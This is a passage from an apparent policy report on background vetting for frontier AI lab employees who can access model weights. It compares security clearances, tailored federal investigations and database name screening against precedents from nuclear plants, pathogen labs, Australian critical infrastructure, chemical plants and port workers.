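The main practical difficulty with such briefings is that recipients can't repeat what they hear to colleagues who lack clearances. They may also need access to a specially secured room. Mitch and colleagues therefore suggest "tearlines" as an alternative, which are declassified extracts that describe a threat without revealing how the government learned of it. A lab could give these to engineers who have no clearance.

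Everyone who could do serious harm as an insider needs vetting, and this group is much larger than the group that needs classified briefings. The head of security belongs to both groups, but an engineer who maintains the servers that store the weights needs vetting and probably has no use for a classified briefing.

Giving security clearances to a few executives and security staff is useful because the government then investigates people who may be able to override the lab's access controls. But a lab could truthfully say that its leadership had clearances while the government had checked almost nobody who works with the weights every day.

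Commentary on AI security sometimes fails to distinguish classified work from valuable work. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, argues that a secure AI programme is impossible without "cleared, vetted professionals". Its main example is a programme that the government launches in a highly secure environment. If that work were classified, the staff would need clearances anyway. That justification doesn't apply to a commercial lab just because its weights are equally valuable.

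### Which labs have clearances now?

Some lab staff already hold clearances, but public information is patchy. According to Mitch and colleagues, Google already handles classified data, and both Google and Microsoft take part in classified intelligence-sharing. Newer labs may lack the infrastructure for this. OpenAI had at least some researchers with clearances by January 2025, when it announced that they would advise the US national laboratories on AI safety in nuclear security work.

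Information is scarce partly because Part 117 bars companies from using a facility clearance for advertising or promotion. They can still mention in a job advertisement that the position requires a clearance, so recruitment pages are often more informative than press releases. But recruitment pages don't show how many people hold clearances or whether any of them can access the weights of commercial models.

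### What does a lab learn from a denial?

If DCSA denies a researcher a clearance, it notifies the lab, which must immediately keep her away from classified information. Part 117 does not require DCSA to tell the lab why, and it does not require the lab to dismiss her or restrict her access to its commercial models.

The reason could be serious, such as investigators finding that she concealed payments from a foreign government. But the adjudicator might have had doubts about her parents in Chengdu and resolved them against her, as the order requires, or she might have unpaid debts or a history of drug use. The lab would receive the same notice in each case. It could ask her for the reason, since she has a right to an explanation, but it would have to rely on her account alone.

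Other outcomes are even harder to interpret. DCSA can withdraw a temporary clearance while it looks into new information, and this does not count as a denial. An employee may also drop out of the process. The lab must report that to the government along with the reason, but she might have dropped out because she had something to hide or because she didn't want to list every foreign friend on a form.

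If the government denied someone a clearance, the lab would need to know at least what kind of concern the government had. Without that, the lab could treat every denial as a warning about espionage, which would wrongly restrict people rejected for other reasons, or ignore denials and look reckless if someone who had been denied later stole a model.

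## How would a background investigation without a clearance work?

A security clearance combines an investigation with a government decision, and a lab mostly wants the investigation. Under the tailored option Mitch and colleagues propose, DCSA would run selected checks and the lab would make the decision about the person.

An investigation without a clearance would avoid several problems with clearances. Nobody would need access to classified information to qualify, and the lab could learn why someone had raised a concern. DCSA could also leave out questions that are poorly suited to AI staff, such as those about past drug use. But Mitch and colleagues don't specify the new authorities, programmes and procedures that DCSA would need first.

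### One investigation, step by step

Take the researcher from Chengdu again, but suppose that she now trains the lab's commercial models and has access to their weights. Her investigation might go like this:

1. The lab tells DCSA what her job lets her access, and she consents to the investigation in writing.
2. She fills in a questionnaire about her foreign relatives and contacts, travel, income, debts and outside jobs.
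3. DCSA searches criminal, financial and travel records, and asks the FBI and the intelligence agencies whether they hold anything on her or her contacts.
4. An investigator interviews her about anything that needs explaining, such as the start-up in Singapore that she advises.
5. DCSA sends its findings to the lab.
6. The lab gives her access, restricts it, or asks her to change something first, for example by leaving the start-up.

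Lying to a federal investigator would be riskier for her than lying on the lab's own forms, because knowingly making a false statement to the investigator can be a crime. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also notes that false statements in government vetting can have legal consequences beyond losing a job.

### What is missing

Federal vetting normally starts from a person's relationship with the government. The government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet* describes decisions about who should have access to its buildings and computer systems, and who should hold positions that could affect national security. An annex to another RAND report describes suitability and fitness checks, which agencies use to decide who may work for the government or on its behalf. A researcher at an AI lab has no such access or position and does not work for the government or on its behalf.

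Executive Order 13467, which organises federal vetting, also covers people who deal with the executive branch in other ways that require vetting. An administration might try to fit lab staff into that category, but the order seems to assume that something else already requires the vetting, and a voluntary partnership would not require it.

The president could amend the order, but Congress would probably also have to amend the federal statute that entitles DCSA to criminal records from state and local police. The statute applies only to listed purposes, such as clearances, federal jobs and military service, and employment at a private AI lab is not one of them. Without that change, DCSA would have to investigate with fewer records than it normally uses.

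The Privacy Act of 1974 is a limited obstacle to sharing the findings. It generally stops an agency from disclosing records about a citizen or permanent resident without their written consent, but the researcher could give that consent at the start. An agency can also disclose records for a "routine use" that it has announced publicly and that is compatible with the reason it collected them.

A bigger problem is that the act gives her a right to see her own records, with some exceptions. One exception protects confidential sources in investigations for federal employment, federal contracts and access to classified information. An investigation for a private job doesn't fit that description, so DCSA might not be able to promise confidentiality to a former colleague who talks to it about her. Congress could extend the exception to cover AI labs.

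Classified information is harder to share because an applicant's consent does not permit its release, and most hiring managers at a lab have no clearance. The agency that collected the information also usually controls whether others may share it. If the FBI learned about an applicant from an agent inside a foreign intelligence service, it might refuse to let DCSA reveal anything, and the lab could then receive a clean report on someone the FBI was watching.

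Federal agencies normally pay DCSA for the investigations they request, and the Pentagon pays for those of its contractors. Neither arrangement covers a lab with no government contract, so DCSA would need authority and a procedure to bill the lab. A shortage of investigators would matter more than the price, which a frontier lab should easily be able to afford. DCSA charges several thousand dollars for its most thorough investigation, so 100 of them would cost well under a million dollars.

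Gekker and colleagues also call for statutory authority, standard criteria for which companies must comply, and protection for the proprietary information companies hand over. The experts they consulted ranked adapting government background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness among possible AI security projects, but did not put it in their top ten for importance. That seems about right for a fairly cheap measure that addresses only one route of attack.

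### Should the lab get the facts or only a recommendation?

Mitch and colleagues propose that the government share its findings, while Just Security suggests that it share only a recommendation. This choice affects who makes the decision in practice.

Suppose investigators discover two things that the researcher does not know. Company records show that a Chinese state fund owns most of the start-up in Singapore, and an intercepted message shows that a Chinese intelligence officer has proposed approaching her.

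If DCSA sends the facts, it can tell the lab about the start-up but not about the message. The lab can then ask her about the start-up. She might agree to leave it, or show that investigators confused it with another company of the same name. If the lab rejects her and she sues for national-origin discrimination, it can explain its reasons and produce evidence. But if the lab gives her access and she later leaks something, the file will show that it had a warning.

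The lab would also have to protect the investigation files. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on about 21.5 million people. Files on AI researchers' debts and relatives would cover fewer people, but a foreign intelligence service would find them very useful for recruitment.

DCSA could draw on both discoveries without revealing either by advising the lab not to give her access to the weights. This protects the government's sources best, but she can't answer a concern that nobody has described to her. Following voluntary government advice also probably wouldn't protect the lab under Title VII's national-security exception. If she sued, the lab would have no evidence of its own that the advice was sound.

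The lab would formally be free to ignore the recommendation. In practice few labs would, because an executive who overrode a government warning would have no defence if the employee later stole a model. The government would therefore in effect make the decision without having to justify it.

A compromise seems better than either. The investigator could ask her about the unclassified concerns in the interview and include her answers in the report. DCSA could then send the lab those facts, a recommendation and the general type of concern, and withhold only the classified details. In this example she has done nothing wrong, and the best response to the intercepted message may be to warn her that someone might approach her.

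### Nuclear power plants

American nuclear plants investigate their own staff and decide whom to trust, while the government supplies an FBI criminal history check. Section 149 of the Atomic Energy Act requires this check for people who will have unescorted access to a plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, requires the rest of the investigation in its regulations (eCFR, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*).

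The rule covers anyone who will enter protected areas without an escort. It also covers people who could harm the plant's safety or security by electronic means, even if they work remotely, as well as guards and the officials who approve access. An applicant goes through these steps:

1. They consent in writing, and the plant tells them that they may review the information it collects and correct mistakes. They can withdraw at any time, but this ends the application, and other plants can see that they withdrew.
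2. The plant verifies their identity and, for foreign nationals, their immigration status. It questions past employers. If one doesn't reply within three business days, the plant must find another source.
3. The plant examines their credit history and speaks to referees, who can't be close relatives or members of their household.
4. The plant sends their fingerprints to the NRC, which obtains their criminal record from the FBI and passes it back.
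5. They take a standard psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist also interviews anyone whose scores raise concern and everyone in the most critical jobs.
6. An official at the plant reviews everything and decides. Only the company that holds the plant's licence can grant unescorted access.

Vetting continues after approval. Staff must learn to recognise worrying behaviour in colleagues, pass an exam on it and take refresher training about once a year. They must report any such behaviour they notice, as well as their own arrests. The plant repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three for critical jobs, which include those with administrative control over important computer systems.

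Under a companion rule on criminal history checks (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), the plant must show applicants their FBI record and give them at least ten days to challenge it before making a final decision against them. It also can't reject them solely because of an arrest that ended in an acquittal or a dismissal.

An AI lab could adopt much of this. The rule's treatment of remote access is particularly useful, because an engineer at home may be able to do more damage than anyone in the office. Nuclear plants also tell one another when they deny someone access, but AI labs have no similar arrangement for warning competitors about people they reject as security risks. Sharing denials would stop a rejected spy from applying to the next lab, but one company's mistake could keep an innocent researcher out of the whole industry.

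But none of the checks above searches counterintelligence records, which are what a lab most lacks. The NRC can also make vetting a condition of operating a nuclear plant, and no federal agency has that power over AI labs. According to the NRC's *Access Authorization*, the agency told plants to be more vigilant about access three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then issued security orders. The Federal Register's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) lists "more thorough employee background investigations" among the results. Plants had until March 2010 to comply with the permanent rule, so the orders tightened vetting years earlier than rulemaking alone would have.

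### Dangerous pathogens

The FBI does search national security records to vet people at laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 created 18 U.S.C. 175b, which makes it a crime for certain "restricted persons" to possess these pathogens and toxins. Restricted persons include people with serious criminal convictions, fugitives, unlawful drug users and people whom a court has committed to a mental institution. They also include nationals of countries that the US designates as state sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran, unless they are US permanent residents.

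A 2002 bioterrorism law added the screening, and 42 CFR part 73 contains the detailed rules for human pathogens. The laboratory registers with the government and names everyone who needs access. Each person sends the FBI a form and fingerprints. The FBI then does a "security risk assessment" by searching criminal, immigration and national security databases, and reports the result to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or, for many animal and plant diseases, the Department of Agriculture.

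That agency decides whether to approve the person, but it must refuse a restricted person. It may also refuse or limit access for anyone a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of being an agent of a foreign power. This second category is close to what AI labs need, because it covers suspected spies even if they have no criminal record.

Approval lasts up to three years. The programme covers a few hundred institutions and several thousand people, which is roughly the scale AI labs might need. The laboratory learns whether the person has approval. The person can appeal, but the government may consider secret evidence without showing it to them.

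The FBI's check is narrower than a tailored investigation because, under the law, the FBI searches databases and does not interview neighbours or former colleagues. For the most dangerous agents, such as Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax, rules that took effect in 2013 therefore also require the institution to assess a person's suitability before giving them access, to keep assessing it afterwards, and to have a procedure for staff to report concerns about themselves and one another. The government introduced these requirements after the FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist who worked with anthrax.

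This division of labour would suit AI labs. The government would search the records that a lab can't see, and the lab would judge what it can see better, such as whether an employee has started copying files unrelated to their work. But a lab would not want to adopt the list of restricted persons, which excludes some people whatever their circumstances. For example, it excludes anyone who has been committed to a mental institution, which is weak evidence about whether they would sell a model.

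### Australia's critical-infrastructure workers

Australia already runs something close to the tailored option. AusCheck, a unit of the Department of Home Affairs, coordinates background checks under the AusCheck Act 2007. It began with airport and seaport workers, who still account for most of its work, and it handles roughly 100,000 or more checks a year. Since 2023, operators of many other kinds of critical infrastructure have also been able to use it.

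Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 and its 2023 rules, operators of assets such as power grids, water systems and certain data centres must manage the risks from their staff. The process for vetting works like this:

1. The company identifies its "critical workers". These are people with access to or control over a critical component, whose absence or compromise could stop the asset from working properly or seriously damage it.
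2. The company decides how to assess them. It can use AusCheck, but doesn't have to.
3. If it uses AusCheck, the worker consents and proves their identity.
4. AusCheck obtains a criminal history check and a security assessment from ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence agency. It can also check the person's right to work.
5. AusCheck advises the company on the results.
6. The company decides whether the worker is suitable. It must consider the advice, whether access would be prejudicial to security, and anything else relevant that it knows.

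ASIO's definition of security includes espionage, sabotage and foreign interference as well as terrorism, so its assessment covers the threats that most concern AI labs. The government advises the employer, who then decides, as Mitch and colleagues propose, but AusCheck doesn't give the employer ASIO's full findings.

If ASIO makes an adverse assessment of a worker, the worker normally receives notice and a statement of the grounds, and can ask a tribunal to review the assessment. The government can withhold the grounds if it certifies that national security requires this. The worker may then have to contest an accusation without knowing what it is. A bare recommendation would create the same problem in the United States.

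AusCheck suggests that a government can offer this service to private companies without giving every worker a clearance or requiring companies to use it. Congress would still have to pass an American equivalent of the AusCheck Act, but the service could start with record searches and add interviews for the most sensitive jobs later. Record searches alone would be easier to set up than full investigations and might provide most of the benefit, since a lab can conduct interviews itself but can't search the FBI's files.

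### Matching the checks to the job

All three systems vet people according to what they could damage, and the proposals for AI labs do the same. Just Security suggests three tiers. Most employees would need only checks on their immigration status and a search of official lists. Those who use unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous biological, chemical or cyber capabilities, would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move the raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and enter continuous vetting. Labs could judge those cases by the adjudicative guidelines used for clearances.

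The contacts review borrows from American arms-export rules, which direct companies in some cases to look for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel, continuing business or financial ties, and continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals. Taken literally, the criterion on contact with nationals would flag almost every researcher who phones their parents in China. A reviewer would have to distinguish such family calls from regular contact with an official who wants to know about the researcher's work.

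The Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from frontier labs, proposes a more demanding scheme. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), divides jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone would complete a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire. The lab would check the answers against sources that a private company can lawfully search. At the top two levels, it would also interview the employee and their referees.

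People with more access would have more duties. People at the third level would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth would also report travel and acknowledge that some actions need two people's approval. Those at the fifth would also accept restrictions on what they can do after leaving. Only people at the fifth level could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times.

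The lab would repeat the vetting every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, a surprisingly small gap given the difference in harm the two groups could do. Asking every employee for clearance-style disclosures also seems excessive. A recruiter with no access to unreleased models would disclose a lot of private information for little security benefit, so Just Security's lighter bottom tier looks more sensible.

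Thiergart and colleagues describe their scheme as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they list whether it is good enough among their main open questions. They say that labs may also need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal authority. The task force wants labs to be able to reach its highest level of security within six months of choosing to do so. If that requires a new statute, Congress would have to pass it well before a lab makes the choice.

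### What this would mean for a lab of 5,000 people

Consider a hypothetical lab with 5,000 employees that adopts three tiers. It might divide them as follows.

| Tier | Employees | Roles | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| List screening | 4,300 | Sales, finance, legal, recruitment, office and most product staff | The lab confirms identity and immigration status, and compares names with public sanctions and export-control lists |
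| Review of foreign contacts | 600 | 350 researchers and engineers who use unreleased models, 150 who work on the core training code, 100 who test for dangerous capabilities | The lab also asks about travel, foreign income, outside jobs and contacts, and follows up on anything unusual |
| Full investigation | 100 | 20 who can copy the weights, 30 who run the servers or hold encryption keys, 25 who can disable safeguards, 25 security staff, vetting officials and executives who can override controls | DCSA investigates and interviews them, and continuous vetting follows |

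Only the 100 people in the top tier, 2% of the workforce, would need a DCSA investigation. The lab could vet everyone else itself, though a government search of counterintelligence records would make vetting the middle tier much more useful. The government might also check the bottom tier against the terrorist watchlist, but this would add little protection because those people have no sensitive access.

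Before running even the simplest checks, the lab has to establish that the applicant is who they claim to be. Gekker and colleagues point out that North Korean operatives have obtained American IT jobs using stolen identities and AI-generated images. A search on a stolen name will probably find nothing incriminating, because the name belongs to an innocent person.

The 100 should include people whose job titles don't suggest much access. An administrator who can reset passwords may be able to give themselves permission to copy weights. Whoever approves access can let in an accomplice, which is why the nuclear rule covers those officials too. A chief executive who never touches the weights belongs in the tier if staff would copy a file on the chief executive's orders.

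If a fifth of the 100 left or changed jobs each year, the lab would need about 20 new investigations annually after the first round. DCSA already has a substantial backlog, according to Mitch and colleagues, so even with so few cases, a new engineer might wait months for approval. Under the task force's draft, a lab can give people provisional access during vetting if it adds other safeguards. For instance, it could have the engineer work alongside someone from the top tier.

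People will also move between tiers. A product engineer who joins the training team should go through the contacts review before getting access to the code, not at the next scheduled check. When someone leaves a sensitive project, the lab should remove their access, or the number of people who need vetting will grow every year.

Making the top tier as small as possible would be a mistake, however. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly restrictive personnel security can create single points of failure and slow research. If only two people can restore a damaged server and one is ill, the lab may give emergency access to someone it has not vetted.

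The numbers in the table also depend on how the lab organises its systems. If it kept its training methods in a shared code repository that 2,000 of the 4,300 people in the bottom tier could read, those 2,000 would belong in the middle tier, which would grow from 600 to 2,600. Restricting access to the repository would probably cost the lab less than reviewing the foreign contacts of 2,000 more people.

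## How would screening names against federal databases work?

Database screening keeps only one part of a background investigation, the search of government records, which a lab can't do itself. Nobody interviews the applicant or their former colleagues, so the check is cheap enough to run on hundreds of people. But its reliability is limited by the databases the agency searches and by how well the agency can tell one person from another.

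### From the lab to the agency and back

Mitch and colleagues describe the idea in a few sentences and don't name a legal authority for it. Judging by existing programmes, a check on an applicant named Zhang Wei might go like this:

1. The lab explains what it will send and to whom, and he consents in writing. He gives his name in Chinese characters as well as Latin letters, any earlier names, his date and place of birth, and his passport number.
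2. He takes his passport to an enrolment centre, where staff check it and take his fingerprints.
3. Software compares his details with each database and scores the possible matches. Most people have no close match and pass at this stage.
4. If there is a close match, an analyst compares whatever else the record contains, such as a photograph or travel dates. The analyst may ask for another detail without saying why.
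5. The lab receives a pass or a fail for each category of concern: foreign intelligence, terrorism and serious crime.
6. The agency keeps his details and compares them with new records until the lab reports that he has left.

Sometimes the analyst won't be able to tell whether a record is about the applicant, because it contains only a name and a rough age. If the agency treats these cases as fails, it will exclude harmless people with common names. If it treats them as passes, the lab will think the government is surer than it is. It would be better to report these cases as unresolved and offer the applicant an interview.

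A foreign intelligence service could also learn from the results. It could have several recruits apply to labs and see who gets a sensitive job. Getting one would suggest that the US government didn't know about that recruit. Labs turn people down for many other reasons, so the service couldn't be certain, but the FBI may still be reluctant to let its counterintelligence files affect a result that applicants can guess.

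### Why names cause mistakes

Nearly 300,000 people in China have the name Zhang Wei. If their birth dates were spread evenly over 60 years, about 13 of them would share any given date of birth. Both figures exclude people whose names use different Chinese characters but are also spelled "Zhang Wei" in Latin letters.

One person's name can also be spelled several ways. The surname Zhang is usually spelled Cheung in Hong Kong and Chang in Taiwan, and Muhammad has at least a dozen common spellings. A search for one exact spelling would miss the others, so screening software looks for names that sound similar or differ by a few letters. A looser search finds more of the people it is meant to find, but it also returns more people who merely have similar names.

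The FBI knows how much work name screening creates because it searches its case files for the names of people applying for US citizenship. According to statements it filed in court around 2007, about two-thirds of the names came back within days with no record. A second search by hand cleared roughly another fifth. Staff had to review files for the remaining tenth or so, and they found damaging information about fewer than 1% of applicants. In mid-2007, more than 100,000 applicants had been waiting for over a year. Many of the files were on paper then, so a check today should be faster.

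Fingerprints solve much of the problem for criminal records, because the FBI ties those records to prints that police take on arrest. Another Zhang Wei's conviction won't appear under this applicant's prints, and someone with a conviction can't hide it by changing his name. The government also takes fingerprints from most foreign visitors, so prints may reveal that someone once entered the country under another name. But fingerprints don't help when an intercepted message mentions a machine-learning researcher called Zhang Wei, because the message comes with no prints to compare.

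Requiring people to appear in person is useful in itself. North Korean operatives who get remote American jobs under stolen names would have to turn up at an enrolment centre, or send an accomplice whose fingerprints would then be on file.

### What the databases contain

| Records | How a person gets into them | What identifies the person | Would they reveal a spy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist watchlist | Officials know or reasonably suspect that the person is involved in terrorism | Name and date of birth, sometimes a photograph or fingerprints | Only one also suspected of terrorism |
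| FBI criminal histories | Police arrest the person and send in fingerprints | Fingerprints | Only after an arrest |
| Immigration and travel records | The person applies for a visa or immigration status, or crosses the border | Passport, and usually fingerprints for foreign visitors | Indirectly, for example through a trip the person hid |
| Counterintelligence files | The name comes up in an investigation, an intercepted message or a source's report | Often little more than a name | Yes, if someone has noticed them |

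The watchlist has the clearest standard for entry, which is reasonable suspicion of terrorism. This requires much less evidence than a conviction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* (2024), analysts at the FBI or the National Counterterrorism Center vet every nomination, and the FBI centre that manages the list then reviews it. An engineer who had passed model weights to Chinese intelligence would not belong on the list, however strong the evidence against him, because espionage is not terrorism, and he would pass the screening if he had no other record.

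The Congressional Research Service (2023), which advises Congress, describes the list as a tool for sharing information when officials meet someone at the border, in an airport or during a traffic stop. But the 2003 presidential directive behind the list, Homeland Security Presidential Directive 6, also required DHS to write guidelines for using it in private-sector screening with "a substantial bearing on homeland security". In 2007 GAO found that DHS still hadn't finished them. Chemical plants and ports eventually got access through separate programmes.

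### Who may benefit from FBI criminal records

Under 28 U.S.C. 534, the Attorney General can exchange criminal records with federal, state, local and tribal authorities for their official use. The statute does not list private employers, and the FBI can stop sharing records with an agency that passes them to outsiders.

Public Law 92-544, from 1972, lets the FBI give records to federally insured banks. It also lets the FBI give them to state and local agencies that vet people for jobs and licences, if a state statute authorises this and the Attorney General approves the statute. To be approved, the statute must require fingerprints, specify which kinds of worker it covers, and bar private companies from receiving the record itself. Instead, a state official reads the record and tells the employer whether the person is suitable. So employers generally benefit from FBI records only if a legislature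 has decided that their line of work needs them.

California could pass a law requiring a fingerprint check for people with access to frontier model weights, and put a state agency in charge of it. This wouldn't need an act of Congress, but the check would cover only criminal records, and states can't access the FBI's counterintelligence files.

An applicant can also order their own FBI record for $18 and show it to a lab. But California makes it a misdemeanour for an employer to ask someone to order their own state criminal record, so a cautious lab would probably not ask for the federal one either.

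Someone also has to interpret criminal records. In a 2006 report to Congress, the Justice Department said that about half of the FBI's arrest records didn't show how the case had ended. An agency that failed everyone with an arrest would reject people who had been acquitted, so its staff would sometimes have to call the court to learn the outcome. The report also recommended opening FBI records to more private employers, with privacy safeguards and priority for fields such as critical infrastructure. Congress has not adopted this as a general rule.

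### Immigration and counterintelligence records

Labs can already use E-Verify, a federal website that checks whether a new employee may work in the United States. It doesn't show what the person wrote on a visa application or where they have travelled. The Immigration and Nationality Act makes the State Department's visa records confidential and allows their use only for administering or enforcing immigration law and other US laws. A statute on vetting AI staff would presumably count as one of those laws, but a voluntary agreement between a lab and an agency probably wouldn't.

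People appear in counterintelligence files for different reasons. The FBI suspects some of them of spying, while others once shared a flat with a suspect. A simple name search would find both groups, so an agency would have to decide how much suspicion is enough to fail someone.

A memorandum that President Trump signed in October 2017 supports wider screening, at least within the government. It tells agencies to combine and share information on "national security threat actors", a category that includes hackers, weapons proliferators, transnational criminals and people who work for foreign intelligence services. If agencies pooled what they know about suspected foreign agents, a screener could search it once instead of asking each agency separately.

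The memorandum does much less for a lab. It is addressed to federal agencies and doesn't give private employers a right to the results. It also can't override a statute, so the limits on criminal and visa records still apply. And it hasn't turned the watchlist into a list of spies. The FBI centre that manages the list now has a broader name, the Threat Screening Center, but in September 2026 GAO's *Chemical Security* still described the list as covering people with a link to terrorism.

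A 2018 memorandum created the National Vetting Center. Intelligence agencies use it to check people who want to travel to the United States against classified records and send a response to the agency that decides whether to let them travel. This arrangement might suit AI labs because they would never need to see the classified records. But the center supports government decisions, mostly on travel and immigration, so the government would have to extend its mandate to cover private-sector jobs.

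### Chemical plants

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), one of the precedents Mitch and colleagues cite, has ended. DHS set up the programme in 2007 for plants whose chemicals terrorists might steal or release. By 2023 it covered about 3,200 high-risk facilities, out of roughly 45,000 with hazardous chemicals.

Each facility had to check the identity, criminal history and right to work of anyone with unescorted access to its restricted areas. It also had to find out whether they had terrorist ties, which a company can't do alone. CISA began screening names for the riskiest facilities in December 2015, and CISA (2019) extended this to all of them. Facilities had four options:

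- They could send people's details to CISA, which compared them with the watchlist and kept checking.
- They could rely on another DHS vetting programme that the person had already been through, such as the one for drivers of hazardous materials.
- They could scan a port worker's card electronically.
- They could look at a badge from any federal programme that periodically checks for terrorist ties. CISA warned that this was less secure, because a guard might not notice that a badge was fake, expired or revoked.

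For the first option, a facility had to supply at least a person's first and last name, date of birth, and gender or citizenship, according to ALL4, an environmental consultancy. Those details may not be enough to distinguish between people who share a name.

When the programme ended, CISA was continuously screening about 500,000 people for about $500,000 a year, or about a dollar per person. In a letter to GAO, DHS said the screening had identified 13 people on the watchlist, slightly more than the "at least ten" in Mitch and colleagues' report. The letter doesn't say whether any of the 13 had meant to do harm or whether they lost their access.

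CFATS is also a weaker precedent for a pass-or-fail service than it looks, because CISA did not routinely tell facilities about matches. Its policy was to contact a facility where appropriate, for example to prevent a serious threat, if law enforcement and intelligence needs allowed. This could let the FBI watch a suspect without alerting him, but a lab that joined a scheme on the same terms might never learn that one of its engineers was a match.

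Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. According to an official in Industrial Cyber's *CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security*, CISA had been vetting about 9,000 names a month, so it estimated that plants had made decisions about 36,000 unvetted people within four months. Chemistry World's *Six month gap in vetting people with access to high-risk chemicals* later reported an estimate of 54,000. These figures assume that plants kept hiring at the same rate, because CISA no longer had the names.

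CISA still held the programme's data after its authority to run the programme ended. In January 2024 hackers broke into the online system through which facilities had submitted their security plans and staff details. CISA found no evidence that the hackers took any data, but it warned those affected that the hackers might have seen it. An agency that screened AI staff should therefore keep as little data as possible and delete people's details when they leave.

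Some companies want the screening back. GAO interviewed the sector's coordinating council, three trade associations and six chemical companies, and all of them considered the loss of screening the biggest security challenge since CFATS ended. GAO chose the interviewees and says their views don't represent the whole industry, but the complaint is still notable because companies don't often object to losing a regulatory requirement.

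In September 2026 GAO recommended that CISA find a voluntary way to screen chemical workers and ask Congress for authority if necessary. DHS refused, saying that collecting sensitive personal information voluntarily would raise legal, privacy, compliance and resource problems, including how to give people redress. CISA also told GAO that a voluntary scheme might attract far more facilities than the old one, and that it couldn't predict how many.

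DHS has a point about the missing legal framework, but its practical objections are weaker. The old programme cost very little, and GAO notes that CISA could limit the size of a new one. The worry about unpredictable demand barely applies to frontier labs, because there are only a handful of them. Still, if DHS won't voluntarily resume screening chemical workers, which it did for almost eight years, it seems unlikely to start screening AI researchers.

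### Port workers

The programme for port workers is still running and uses more kinds of record. Under the Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002, anyone who enters without an escort the secure areas of regulated ports and ships needs a Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC). About 2.3 million people had one in December 2025, according to GAO's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2026).

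The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of DHS, decides who gets a card. Applicants pay a fee, show proof of identity and citizenship, and give their fingerprints. TSA then searches terrorism, immigration and criminal databases. If it finds something disqualifying, it must tell the applicant what it found and how to appeal or ask for a waiver. The card normally lasts five years, and TSA keeps checking the holder in near real time.

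TSA's regulations list the disqualifying crimes. A conviction for espionage, treason, sedition or terrorism disqualifies someone for life. Murder and some explosives offences are also permanent bars, but TSA can waive them. Other crimes, such as smuggling, bribery and robbery, disqualify someone only if the conviction was in the past seven years or the person left prison in the past five.

This list would need changes for AI labs. It doesn't mention theft of trade secrets, which is probably the crime a lab would most want to know about. The act lets TSA refuse someone who has no conviction, but the general ground for doing so is that the person poses a "terrorism security risk". A suspected spy who hasn't been prosecuted might therefore get a card.

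Non-citizens can qualify for a TWIC, including permanent residents, refugees, asylees and people on many temporary work visas, such as the H-1B and O-1 visas that AI researchers often hold. TWIC shows that the government can screen foreign workers without giving them security clearances, although it may find fewer records on recent arrivals.

RAND, which runs a research centre for DHS, assessed the programme at Congress's request. Its researchers surveyed 45 maritime facilities and interviewed nearly 200 people who worked there. The centre published its assessment in August 2019, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General (2021). DHS's *Results from the Assessment of the Risk Mitigation Value of the Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2020) gives the main findings.

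RAND judged the vetting standards and the fee appropriate. A card then cost $125.25, which covered enrolment, vetting and five years of upkeep. At that price, the hypothetical lab could screen all 700 people in its top two tiers for under $90,000. TSA approved more than half of recent applicants within two days and made 99% of its decisions in under 30 days. Appeals took 26 days on average and waivers took 47.

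RAND found that TWIC works best against known or suspected terrorists who need regular access to a port. It is less effective against someone who needs to get in only once, and even with good card readers it would miss an attacker with a "clean" history. A spy at an AI lab is likely to have a clean history and may need only one successful theft.

RAND couldn't estimate how much security TWIC alone provides. Instead, it calculated how many attacks a 2016 rule would have to prevent to pay for itself. The rule, which Congress had delayed, required certain facilities to use electronic card readers. It would cost $37.7 million a year, so it would have to prevent one smaller attack every 54 years or one larger attack every 195 years. RAND doubted that it would, because terrorists had rarely tried to attack ports. This result applies only to the card readers, so it doesn't show that vetting port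 workers is a waste of money. The calculation might look better for AI labs because states have a continuing interest in stealing their technology, but nobody knows how many thefts a database check would prevent.

A later problem with TWIC, that people can still get in after their cards are revoked, is more instructive for labs. TSA can revoke a card when it finds a new disqualifying offence, but at present only cruise terminals have to use readers that check for revoked cards. Other facilities can look up the eight-digit card number in an online spreadsheet, but officials at one port told GAO that security staff often don't. At another port, a worker whose card was on the cancelled list got in with his father's.

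A lab could avoid this fairly easily, because most of what it needs to protect is behind a login. If the agency reported a new concern about someone, the lab could suspend that person's access to model weights within minutes. But it would also have to cut off any access the person had through shared accounts, and name a staff member to receive these reports at weekends.

### Which agency could screen AI applicants today?

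No agency has clear authority to offer labs the whole service.

TSA has the enrolment centres, software and experience to screen lab employees, but its TWIC programme covers maritime workers. About 21 million travellers belong to TSA PreCheck, which involves similar checks, and an employee's membership might give a lab some reassurance. But most foreigners on temporary visas can't join, and membership is very weak evidence that someone won't commit espionage.

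CISA could try to rely on its role as the agency responsible for several critical-infrastructure sectors, including information technology. The law lets it set up programmes that help companies identify and reduce threats to their systems. A lab that counts as part of the sector could argue that staff screening serves this purpose. However, CISA has not formally assessed whether the same power covers voluntary screening of chemical workers, and it says it has no explicit authority to restart the old programme.

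The FBI has the most useful records. It can sometimes warn a company about a particular person, but the statutes on criminal records don't allow it to report the results of routine applicant screening to a private AI company.

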